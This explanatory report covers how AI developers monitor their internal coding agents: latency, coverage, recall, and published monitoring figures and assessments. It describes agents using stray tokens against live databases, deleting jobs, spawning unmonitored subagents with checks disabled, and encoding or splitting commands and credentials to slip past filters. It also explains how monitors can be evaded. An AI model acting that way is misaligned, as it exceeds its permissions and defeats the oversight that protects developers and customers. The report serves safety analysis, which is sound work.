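# Monitoring AI Agents by Reading Their Reasoning: Delay, Encoded Commands and Unmonitored Traffic

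## Agents, reasoning traces and monitors

In AI agent monitoring, one AI model reads the records of another as it works, or soon afterwards, and flags signs of misbehaviour for people to review. Companies that develop the most advanced models monitor the agents they use internally, which write code, run experiments and help to train other models. The monitor may read what an agent did, the reasoning it wrote along the way, or both. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such systems on their own agents. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a brief from an AI governance research organisation, no other company appears to have published anything about its own. How much protection a monitor gives depends on how quickly it flags misbehaviour, whether it detects disguised harmful commands, and how much of the agents' work it reads.

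The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. The model in an agent only produces text. Software called the harness finds the requests to use a tool (tool calls) in that text, executes them and returns the results to the model. Since every action passes through the harness, it is the natural place to keep a log and attach a monitor.

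### One session, step by step

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets gives its engineers a coding agent. The company and the agent are invented, and they will serve as the example from here on. On a Wednesday morning an engineer types an instruction: the refund test has been failing since yesterday, find out why and fix it. (A test here is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right answer.)

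Before acting, the model writes that it should look at the error message first, and that running this one test will be quicker than running all of them. This text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which a model writes while working out what to do, before its action or answer. The model then makes a tool call, in this case a command to run the refund test. The harness executes the command and returns the result: the test expected a refund of 40.00 and got 39.99. The model writes that the likely cause is a rounding error, opens the file that computes refunds, changes a line and reruns the test, which passes. A simple task may take four turns of this loop, and a hard one may take thousands. A session is the full record of a run, from the instruction to the final output. The company's agent traffic is all the sessions its agents produce.

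Later in the session, a second refund test needs a database that rejects the agent's login. The agent searches the machine for another way in and, in a settings file unrelated to refunds, finds an access token for the company's live customer database. An access token is a string of characters that works like a password. The agent then writes a command that uses the token to reset the tables the test needs. The engineer never authorised this. What happens next depends on the agent's permissions, meaning everything its account and credentials allow it to read, change, run or send.

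| What the agent holds | Why the refund task needs it | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Read access to the company's code | To find the fault | Little by itself, but the code may contain passwords |
| Write access to its own branch, a separate copy of the code | To make the fix | Little, so long as an engineer reviews the change before it joins the main copy |
| A command line on a development machine | To run the tests | Files on that machine, and other people's jobs if they share it |
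| Internet access | To download a missing library | Confidentiality: whatever the agent can read, it can send out |
| Write access to the deployment pipeline, the automated steps that put new code in front of customers | It does not | The live shop, which could receive faulty code that nobody has reviewed |
| The token from the settings file | It does not | Customer records, and the backups too if the token reaches them |

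The last two rows are the avoidable ones. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) uses almost the same example and proposes deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that fixing a failing test does not also bring write access to the pipeline. Permissions are often looser in practice. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists recurring problems with coding agents, including credentials that are broader or longer-lived than the task requires and routine development sessions that can reach live systems. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the possible damage depends on what the agent can do, which a warning in its instructions does not change.

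A real incident also involved a stray token. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how a coding agent at the company PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch in April 2026. The agent found a token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups on that volume. Two months earlier, an agent working for DataTalks.Club had deleted a live database and its automated snapshots. Both companies recovered their data only because their hosting providers held copies that the agents could not reach.

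Developers test models before giving them permissions like these, but a test is usually shorter and tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company saw failures its pre-deployment tests had not captured during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long stretches, and that it paused access. A model that keeps trying after an obstacle has more chances to try something it should not, and steps that each look acceptable can add up to something no one would approve. The stakes are also higher inside a developer than outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that internal agents may run with fewer guardrails than public products and may have access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agents can cause harm without malice. Anthropic's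 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes logged internal incidents that the company attributes to overeagerness, including one agent deleting shared branches after misreading an instruction and another uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

### Filters and monitors

The ticket company could try to protect its database with a filter, a fixed rule that blocks or flags commands by matching their text. One rule might block every command that contains the live database's name. Another might automatically allow every command that begins with an approved word. Filters are fast, cost almost nothing to run and always treat identical commands the same way.

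Filters are also literal. A rule against the word "delete" blocks a harmless note about deleting an unused comment, but misses a command that empties a table without using that word. If the agent saves its commands in a file and then runs the file, the filter checks only the file's name. Encoding a command, which replaces its characters with others, also hides it from the filter, as does splitting it into pieces that are joined only when it runs. Approval rules can let harmful commands through just as easily. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI staff who had approved every command starting with "python", which allows any program written in that programming language to run.

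A monitor is a model that reads sessions and judges whether the agent is misbehaving, based on what a command would do and whether anybody asked for it. Anthropic instructs the model that reviews its coding agent's actions to judge an action by its real effect rather than its surface text, so if the agent writes something to a file and runs it, the model has to judge the file's contents. In the ticket company's case, a monitor could compare the request (fix a refund test) with the action (reset tables in the live database) and flag the mismatch, even though no one had written a rule about refunds or tokens.

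A monitor is more flexible than a text match, but it is slower, costs money for every session it reads, may judge two near-identical sessions differently, and can be fooled by misleading text. The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic controls, which behave the same way every time, from probabilistic ones such as AI classifiers, and advises against relying on detection alone. Some deterministic controls are much harder to evade than a text filter. A sandbox, meaning a closed-off environment in which the agent runs, or a read-only token removes an ability no matter how the agent words its command.

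### What the monitor may see

A developer has to decide which parts of the session the monitor reads. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses three options: the agent's actions and final answer, the reasoning trace alone, or all of the agent's messages.

The agent's actions alone would be enough to detect the use of the stolen token, because the tool calls include the search through the settings files and the command against the live database. But suppose that the agent could not find the rounding error and edited the test to expect 39.99. That edit might be right, because the payment provider rounds down and the old test was out of date. Or it might only remove the error message while customers go on losing a cent. The edit would be identical in both cases, but the reasoning trace may distinguish them. In the first case, the agent might cite the provider's rounding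 rule. In the second, it might write that the cause is still unknown and that changing the expected value will make the test pass. Reading only the reasoning is not enough either, because a plan in the trace does not establish that the agent carried it out. A monitor that sees both reasoning and actions can check whether the agent did what it planned.

There is still a serious case for withholding the reasoning from a monitor. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its action reviewer reads, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision with a plausible excuse. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted to hijack any model that reads them (prompt injection). Anthropic regards this kind of review as a complement to reading reasoning, since each can catch misbehavior that the other misses.

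A monitor that reads the trace therefore depends on how informative the trace is, which varies with the task. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), trace reading works best for harms that require complex reasoning, the kind a model has to work through in writing. Using an access token that the agent happens to find requires very little reasoning. Monitorability is the general term for how well a monitor can predict an agent's misbehaviour from what it can see of the agent. OpenAI stresses that this depends on both models, increasing with a more capable monitor and decreasing when the agent's reasoning is more opaque.

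### Before the action or after it

The agent resets the tables in a couple of seconds. Suppose the monitor reaches its verdict twelve minutes later. This delay between the action and the verdict is the latency. If an engineer opens the alert twenty minutes after the verdict, the shop will have been without its customer records for thirty-two minutes before anyone starts the repair.

A pre-action check would have prevented the loss if it had caught the command, because it must finish before the harness runs the action. But the agent has to wait for each verdict, and the delays add up over thousands of tool calls. The check also has to decide based only on what has happened so far in the session. After-the-fact review, also called offline or asynchronous monitoring, reads actions that have already run. It doesn't delay the agent and can cover a whole session at once, but it can only limit the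 consequences of a harmful action. Some systems fall in between. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model follows a session as it unfolds and can pause it. The pause may come too late to stop the action that triggered it but in time to stop the next one.

Whether a twelve-minute delay matters depends on what the agent is permitted to do. A bad edit on the agent's own branch may wait a day for an engineer's review anyway, so the delay does no harm. But customer records sent to an outside server are beyond recovery within a second. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) make the general point that delay can make an otherwise sound control ineffective. Their analysis covers a typical developer's controls, which they pieced together from public documents.

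### Coverage and its denominator

Coverage is the share of agent traffic that a monitor reads. The rest is residual traffic, in which the monitor catches nothing. Both numbers depend on what one counts.

Suppose the ticket company's agents run 100,000 ordinary coding sessions a month, averaging about 50 tool calls each, and the monitor reads them all. The company also runs 400 long trial sessions to see what a new model can do. These average 2,500 tool calls each, and nobody has connected them to the monitor. The monitor then covers 100% of coding sessions, 99.6% of all sessions, 83% of all tool calls (five million of six million), and none of the trial sessions. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only if the company states what it is a percentage of. Even then, it doesn't show which permissions the unread sessions had.

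Gaps in coverage can also arise in less obvious places. An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, a subagent, whose calls the monitor never receives. The record the monitor reads may also be incomplete. Charnock and colleagues explain that running the best monitor on everything is very expensive, so developers often apply cheap monitors widely and keep stronger ones for riskier work. A session can therefore count as covered even if only a weak monitor has read it. GovAI asks companies to report coverage separately for each type of deployment, so the ticket company's figure of zero would at least appear in its report.

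### Two kinds of error

Within the traffic it reads, a monitor can miss a bad session or flag a harmless one. Suppose it reads 1,010 sessions, of which 10 are bad and 1,000 are harmless, and flags 8 of the bad ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of bad sessions that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. (Some sources instead give the false-negative rate, the share of bad sessions that it misses, which is 20% here.) Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The reviewers receive 28 flagged sessions and find something wrong in 8 of them. If the company set the monitor to flag sessions more readily, the monitor might catch a ninth bad session but also raise, say, 60 false alarms instead of 20.

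Measuring recall requires knowing which sessions were bad, and nobody knows this for real traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use synthetic attacks, which are records constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misbehaving agent might take, and count how many the monitor flags. The resulting figure is reliable only to the extent that those records resemble real misbehaviour. It may also cover only the first stage of review. In the set-up that Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct, automated stages sort and summarise the flagged sessions, and people examine only a minority in depth. A later stage can discard a session that the monitor rightly flagged, so GovAI wants companies to report how many synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer.

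## What developers report about their live monitors, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI has one of its strongest models read nearly every internal coding session. Anthropic reads some kinds of traffic in full and samples the rest, sometimes at very low rates. Most public knowledge of either system comes from the company that runs it, though a few outside researchers got a closer look in 2026.

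### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described the monitor it runs over its internal coding agents. The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did in a session, including its tool calls and reasoning trace. At the time it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was among the company's most powerful models. It looks for signs of misbehaviour, and the more severe cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

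This review happens after the agent has acted. At the ticket company, a person would receive the case of the reset tables within half an hour if the monitor rated it severe, and would then have to start restoring the data.

OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from bespoke or local setups, and the company said it was working to close the gap. The obstacle is probably connecting those setups rather than computing power, since reading the last thousandth of the traffic should add only about a thousandth to the work. A monitor can read only the records that reach it, and an agent that somebody runs from a home-made script on a laptop doesn't send it any until an engineer connects the two. Such setups are also unlikely to be a random sample of the company's work, because people tend to build their own tools when the standard ones don't let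 them do something. The 99.9% figure covers only coding traffic, so it doesn't show how much of agents' other work is monitored.

The monitor found agents calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, trying to prompt-inject their own users, and encoding commands in ways that could hide them from monitors. OpenAI thought its models were too eager to work around restrictions to complete the task, especially when the user's request inadvertently encouraged it. It had detected no real case of sabotage, scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). That is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have caught such cases.

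OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the original task. Critics pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with an agent that attacks its user. The OpenAI researcher who announced the system conceded that the wording could have been better, and said the agents' goals don't seem to extend past the end of the session.

In the case behind this exchange, an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times in a row, and the agent eventually began answering with fake instructions, some of which told the recipient to delete its login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. The researcher thought the agent was probably repeating material from its training against prompt injection, since deleting the keys would hardly have stopped the questions. Other readers thought the agent was trying anything that might end the loop. The text alone doesn't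 show which explanation is right. It does show that an agent can produce, without being asked, the kind of text that hijacks a model reading it. The monitor is also a model that reads what the agent writes, and the researcher agreed that OpenAI has to watch for agents that prompt-inject it.

### Objections to the March announcement

When OpenAI uses the same model as both agent and monitor, a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. The researcher accepted this concern and said that OpenAI needs to measure collusion. The argument for using the strongest model anyway was that the misbehaviour seen so far consists mainly of an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. A monitor with the same obsession has no obvious reason to shield another agent, because its own task is to find misbehaviour. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each session, some of them older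 models.

Using a rival's model would be a cleaner solution, but companies find it hard to get permission, according to Rob Wiblin, the presenter of 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode about a review by the evaluation nonprofit METR. Wiblin says companies can test for collusion by giving the monitor constructed records of its own model misbehaving and seeing whether it flags them. He says they mostly don't regard collusion as a current problem and don't yet run such tests at scale.

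Anthropic has run some small tests in which models acted as monitors in situations where a misaligned model might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It observed nothing concerning, but a model wrote the scenarios, which were probably not very realistic, and the grading was largely automatic. Anthropic staff also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing. They chose a substantial minority of these by methods that don't depend on a model's scores, such as random sampling. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate score tampering. In its live monitoring, Anthropic uses an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the work of newer and more capable ones. An older monitor is less likely to share a goal that the new model has picked up, but it may also be less able to interpret the new model's work.

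Another objection was that OpenAI's evidence did not establish the monitor's recall. The monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, plus cases they had not reported. But employees report only what they notice. An engineer at the ticket company would certainly report an empty customer database, but probably not that an agent had changed the expected value in a refund test from 40.00 to 39.99. A monitor could match every employee report and still miss most of the subtle cases. GovAI makes the same criticism.

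The researcher replied that an attack designed to evade the monitor would have to come from the agent, which would first have to think of it. The researcher added that current models' reasoning is very easy to monitor and that the models seem unable to control what appears in it, so the monitor should see the planning. OpenAI was also giving high priority to testing the monitor with deliberate attacks and to training models to obscure their reasoning, to learn what the monitor misses. The reply is fair for attacks that take long planning, but it includes no figure for recall, and it makes the monitor's reliability depend on a property of the agent that may change with the next model.

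A third critic worried that future models could learn from the published coverage rate how closely their developer watches them, but acknowledged the counterargument that a sufficiently capable model would assume somebody reads everything. The OpenAI researcher thought that other companies were doing worse on monitoring and that making it an industry norm mattered more. OpenAI's position seems stronger when the disclosure is a single high figure. An agent gains little from learning that its developer reads 99.9% of coding traffic, and would gain far more from a list of the setups that nobody reads. Anthropic roughly follows this distinction. It publishes its sampling rates but describes its monitoring's specific weaknesses only in an unredacted version of its report, to keep them out of search results and training data. As a result, the public can't judge those weaknesses.

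### Anthropic's two monitors

Anthropic's account of its system is more detailed than OpenAI's, and less flattering. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 had a section on offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and its system card for the model Claude Opus 4.8 lists automated monitoring under its reports from pilot use. Anthropic gave fuller descriptions in an April update on the alignment risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview and in a second Risk Report in August. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the August report at length.

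One of the two monitors reads only the agent's reasoning and tool call at a given step. The other also reads the input the agent received for that step, which normally includes the session so far. Both apply to most internal users, but at very different rates.

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with written reasoning, in the most common agent software | The agent's own text | All |
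| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | The agent's own text | 5% |
| Steps with a potentially consequential tool call, in the most common coding-agent software | The agent's text and its input | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | The agent's text and its input | 0.2% |
| An extra sample of all traffic | The agent's text and its input | 0.02%, not consistently |
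| Whatever the text-only monitor flags | The agent's text and its input | All |

Suppose a session has 20 consequential steps and the system samples each one independently with a probability of 25%. The chance that it samples none is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. Each sampled step includes the history before it, so the monitor will almost certainly read a large part of the session. A harmful command in the last step has only a 25% chance of being read, because no later sample can include it. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance that the monitor reads any of the same 20-step session is only about 4%.

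By August, Anthropic had instructed the monitors to look for severe violations of what the user wanted, deception, deliberate sabotage of the task, attempts to weaken the company's security or the safety of future models, and attempts to make an agent harder to observe. They also look for anything that contributes to any of the eight routes to catastrophe that the company tracks, such as an agent copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything the monitor doesn't understand, arguing that unfamiliar problems tend to look merely odd at first.

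Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's decision to skip steps without a tool call, which it made on the reasoning that a step in which the agent does nothing can't be dangerous. An agent can still plan in such a step, or try to persuade the user of something, and Mowshowitz argues that a monitoring system should leave no area that an agent could know is unmonitored. If a small random sample of everything were monitored, an agent couldn't be sure that any step was unmonitored. The closest thing Anthropic has described is the inconsistent 0.02% sample.

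### How many attacks the monitors catch

The recall figures Anthropic published in April vary considerably by test. The text-only monitor flagged 96% of a set of sessions from SHADE-Arena, a collection of exercises in which an agent pursues a hidden side task during ordinary work. It flagged 97% when Anthropic removed direct discussion of the side goal from the reasoning. It flagged 72% of single passages of reasoning that Anthropic produced by having a model play a misaligned character. The monitor sometimes did not flag cases in which the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it, even where Anthropic would have wanted a flag.

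The monitor that also reads the input detected more when Anthropic let it reason before giving its verdict. In one test of 69 sessions in which Mythos Preview had achieved a hidden side objective, recall rose from 70% to 93%. The monitor also flagged more ordinary internal traffic, up from 0.3% to 1%, so the later stages have about three times as much to sort.

This monitor catches less when transcripts are longer. On a difficult benchmark of 20 cases, it caught 87%. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens (word fragments, enough to fill a long novel) of harmless material before each case, the monitor caught 63%. When Anthropic also put 200,000 tokens after each case, it caught 32%. Anthropic considers this last test less like its live system, which runs the monitor many times during a session. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the drop to 63%, which came from earlier material alone.

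These figures describe the first stage. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarises what remains, and researchers then read about 50 sessions a week. The filter discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads the input. To test whether real attacks would get through the filter, Anthropic hid five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic. Four got through, but five transcripts are too few to establish a rate. Anthropic ran no such test for flags from the text-only monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

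By August the second stage looked worse. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new figures, it cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the attacks that the first stage had correctly flagged. Mowshowitz thinks this is tolerable if the losses are more or less random, since a model that misbehaves repeatedly would still be found, but a real problem if they follow a pattern. The April update contains some evidence of a pattern. Mythos Preview had twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a person. Anthropic thinks the likely cause was the second stage's emphasis on the routes to catastrophe. That emphasis could also have led it to drop a case of ordinary carelessness like the ticket company's emptied tables.

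On live traffic, the pipeline flagged several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took during internal use, along with instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

### Anthropic's case for imperfect monitoring

Anthropic argues that a model which attacked once would probably attack again, giving its monitors another chance to catch it. It doesn't claim that they would catch any given attack. The calculation behind this argument assumes that a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is then *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is greatest when *p* = 1/*n*. This maximum is 44% with three opportunities and falls towards 37% as *n* grows. So with three or more opportunities, even a model with the ideal *p* for attacking exactly once would, more often than not, attack either never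 or at least twice.

That is correct, but it doesn't support Anthropic's broader claim that a model that attacks once would likely do so again. With many opportunities and *p* = 1/*n*, a model has about a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking exactly once and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. So about 58% of the models that attack at all do so exactly once. The broader claim holds only if models attack more often than this. Anthropic does expect imperfect tuning, but if a model errs on the side of caution, any attack it makes is even more likely to be its only one. A second attempt also helps only if the monitors can see it, and they would miss both attempts if both came from the same unread setup.

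Anthropic acknowledges that such setups exist. In April it wrote that the system covered the majority of its agents' use, and in August "large amounts". A model with a good understanding of its situation could in principle predict some of what goes unread, and there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name these. It concludes that the gaps probably act like a fixed reduction in recall and don't give models something they could reliably exploit. It also acknowledges that its protection depends significantly on obscurity, and that certain attack strategies could make recall very low if a model knew them.

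In one incident in the August report, agents went unmonitored without any strategy on their part. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored had given an agent a loosely defined job on a computing cluster that held highly sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks turned off, and these weren't monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the document, notes that people discovered the incident through the deletion itself. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. The offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee, or all use of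 the most sensitive clusters.

The case shows why a coverage percentage is of little use without knowing what permissions the agents had. These sessions must have been a tiny fraction of Anthropic's traffic, but they ran where an agent could do the most damage. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, after incidents in evaluations, a category its earlier work had missed.

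### What the published figures leave out

GovAI concluded in 2026 that outsiders could not assess how effective OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring was overall from what the companies had made public. It criticized OpenAI for relying on employees' reports, and Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer.

Two of GovAI's five recommendations directly address these gaps. One is on coverage by type of deployment, and the other is on how many synthetic attacks reach human review. GovAI also wants companies to publish the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate. This matters because a tired reviewer with 50 sessions to read can dismiss a real attack as easily as a filter can. The other two recommendations are to report the time between an attack and its detection, and to make the synthetic attacks resemble those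 a real misaligned model would attempt.

Each company is ahead of the other on some part of this list. Anthropic breaks down its coverage by type of traffic, and its test with five hidden transcripts and its later August figures on the second stage partly provide the end-to-end number that GovAI asked for. Its April description of the pipeline gives no detection time or escalation rate. OpenAI gives a time of 30 minutes for severe cases to reach a reviewer and a very high coverage figure for one type of work. In March, it offered the comparison with employees' reports as evidence on recall.

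Showing that synthetic attacks resemble real ones is the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by a scheming model to compare them with. Anthropic's results for the same monitor ranged from 72% to 97% on different material, which gives some idea of how much the choice of test matters.

### METR's review of four companies

Evidence beyond the published figures came in May 2026, when the nonprofit METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, released the results of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about "rogue deployments", which METR defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed whether agents inside the companies had the means to start one, might be motivated to try, and had the opportunity given the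 companies' safeguards, which include monitoring.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning traces, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report's publication.

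The companies had other ways to shape the report. Any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it relies on good relations with the companies. It avoided inviting comparisons between them, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR depends on this access, which a company can refuse next time.

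METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. Specifically, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

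METR was more optimistic about reading the reasoning trace. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and because of its design, each company's most capable model could not do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. METR also considered tests of models without their reasoning, experiments on how misleading the traces can be, and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the traces to look legible.

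Anthropic disclosed in August that errors in its training had repeatedly exposed the reasoning trace to the process that calculates rewards. It estimated that this affected between 0.2% and 5.1% of training episodes for recent models, with Mythos Preview the highest. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the trace a poorer guide to what the model will do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes that the exposure did make Mythos Preview harder to monitor.

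The pilot report also drew on a three-week test of a live system inside Anthropic, in which a METR researcher acted in place of a misaligned model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR found that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Unlike the researcher, who could plan privately, current models have to do much of their planning in a trace that the monitor can read, so METR thinks the monitors would be very hard for them to evade. This conclusion holds only where a monitor receives the trace and the trace reflects the model's plan.

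80,000 Hours names the researcher as David Rein. It reports that Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring was unlikely to be good enough to catch a deeply misaligned model in any specific act with high probability. But a model needs many acts to achieve anything significant, and Rein expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most, and to reverse most of what it had done. This estimate is reassuring about a slow takeover of computing resources, but not about harm done in a single step, such as a leak of customer records.

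### Google and Meta

Very little comparable information is available for Google and Meta. GovAI knew of no publication by either company on its offline monitoring. Both gave METR information about how they monitor agents, but METR's report doesn't fill the gap because METR chose not to invite comparisons. Its conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible applied to all four companies.

More is known about a related safeguard, which requires two people to approve access to model weights. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have this rule, so an agent that inherits one employee's permissions can't obtain the weights alone. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but it was unclear in May whether it was in force, and Meta had none that 80,000 Hours knew of. Such a rule limits the damage when a monitor fails, so a company without one depends more on the quality of its monitoring.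 The public can't check whether Meta has such a rule or how good its monitoring is.

### Assessors inside the companies

By autumn several evaluation groups were asking for more than a pilot. Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is already using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover all deployments, and testing the model alone can't reveal that. Apollo proposed placing outside evaluators in the company with access equivalent to an employee's.

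Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that Anthropic had pledged to do something like this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Two months later OpenAI announced its first four assessors: Apollo; METR; Transluce, which investigates the behaviour of AI agents; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work in a secure on-site environment within an agreed scope, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

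NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

Apollo Research's part of the pilot is the most relevant to monitoring. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will study whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they occur during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable. The last two questions are central to OpenAI's reply to its critics in March. Apollo may also publish the conditions and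 limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what the team was not allowed to examine. Transluce has a narrower job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which measure behaviour such as deception in tests and are separate from the monitoring of live traffic.

METR had tentatively planned to repeat its review of the companies in late 2026. Its work has since expanded beyond the original pilot. METR says on its website that it has run a red-teaming exercise (a test by simulated attack) on OpenAI's internal agent monitoring, as well as the one at Anthropic, and has piloted risk assessments with companies including Amazon.

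## Encoded and split commands in recorded cases

Some coding agents that OpenAI monitors wrote commands in base64, apparently to get around restrictions that kept them from finishing a task. Base64 represents any data as text using 64 characters (A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /). Programmers routinely use it for ordinary purposes, such as sending a photograph through an email system designed for text.

*The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes the standard version of Base64. An encoder takes three characters of ordinary text, which a computer stores as 24 bits (ones and zeros), and splits them into four groups of six bits. Six bits can take 64 different values, so each group corresponds to one character in a list of 64. Every three characters of text therefore become four encoded characters, and the six-letter word "refund" becomes "cmVmdW5k".

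The encoding has no key, so anyone who recognises it can decode it immediately with free software. Josefsson warns that it makes a password hard to recognise but does not protect it. People have exposed their passwords by sharing records of network exchanges without realising that others could decode the passwords in them.

### Why matching text fails

The ticket company's rule forbids commands that contain the live database's name. If the agent writes such a command in base64 and has the machine decode it, the name doesn't appear in the text that the filter checks. The filter applies the rule correctly to the encoded text, but the machine runs the decoded command, which the filter hasn't checked.

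Adding the encoded spelling of the name to the rule doesn't help much. Base64 encodes text three characters at a time, so the encoded spelling of a word depends on where the word falls. The word "refund" becomes "cmVmdW5k", but "a refund" becomes "YSByZWZ1bmQ=", which doesn't contain that string. The equals sign fills up an incomplete last group. Some decoders also ignore stray characters, which allows still more spellings of the same data, and Josefsson pointed out in 2006 that this can defeat a comparison of strings. Base64 is also only one of many reversible encodings.

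Splitting is even simpler. A rule that searches for a forbidden word won't find it if its two halves are in different places, and any programming language can join them when the program runs. Each half is harmless by itself and may appear in many ordinary words.

An agent can also spread an action over time. At the ticket company, one step might read a settings file and another might copy a table of customers into a temporary file. An hour later, a third might upload a folder of test results that now includes the copy. Each step has an ordinary use in software work, so even a capable model would struggle to detect the action if it judged one command at a time.

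### Cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI documented a case of splitting by a model it had built for long tasks. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised both, and had its program reassemble them at runtime so that the whole token never appeared as one string.

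The model split a credential, not a command, but the principle is the same. The scanner checked the text for a pattern that did not exist until the program ran. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was taking these steps to get around the scanner. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model obtained the solutions.

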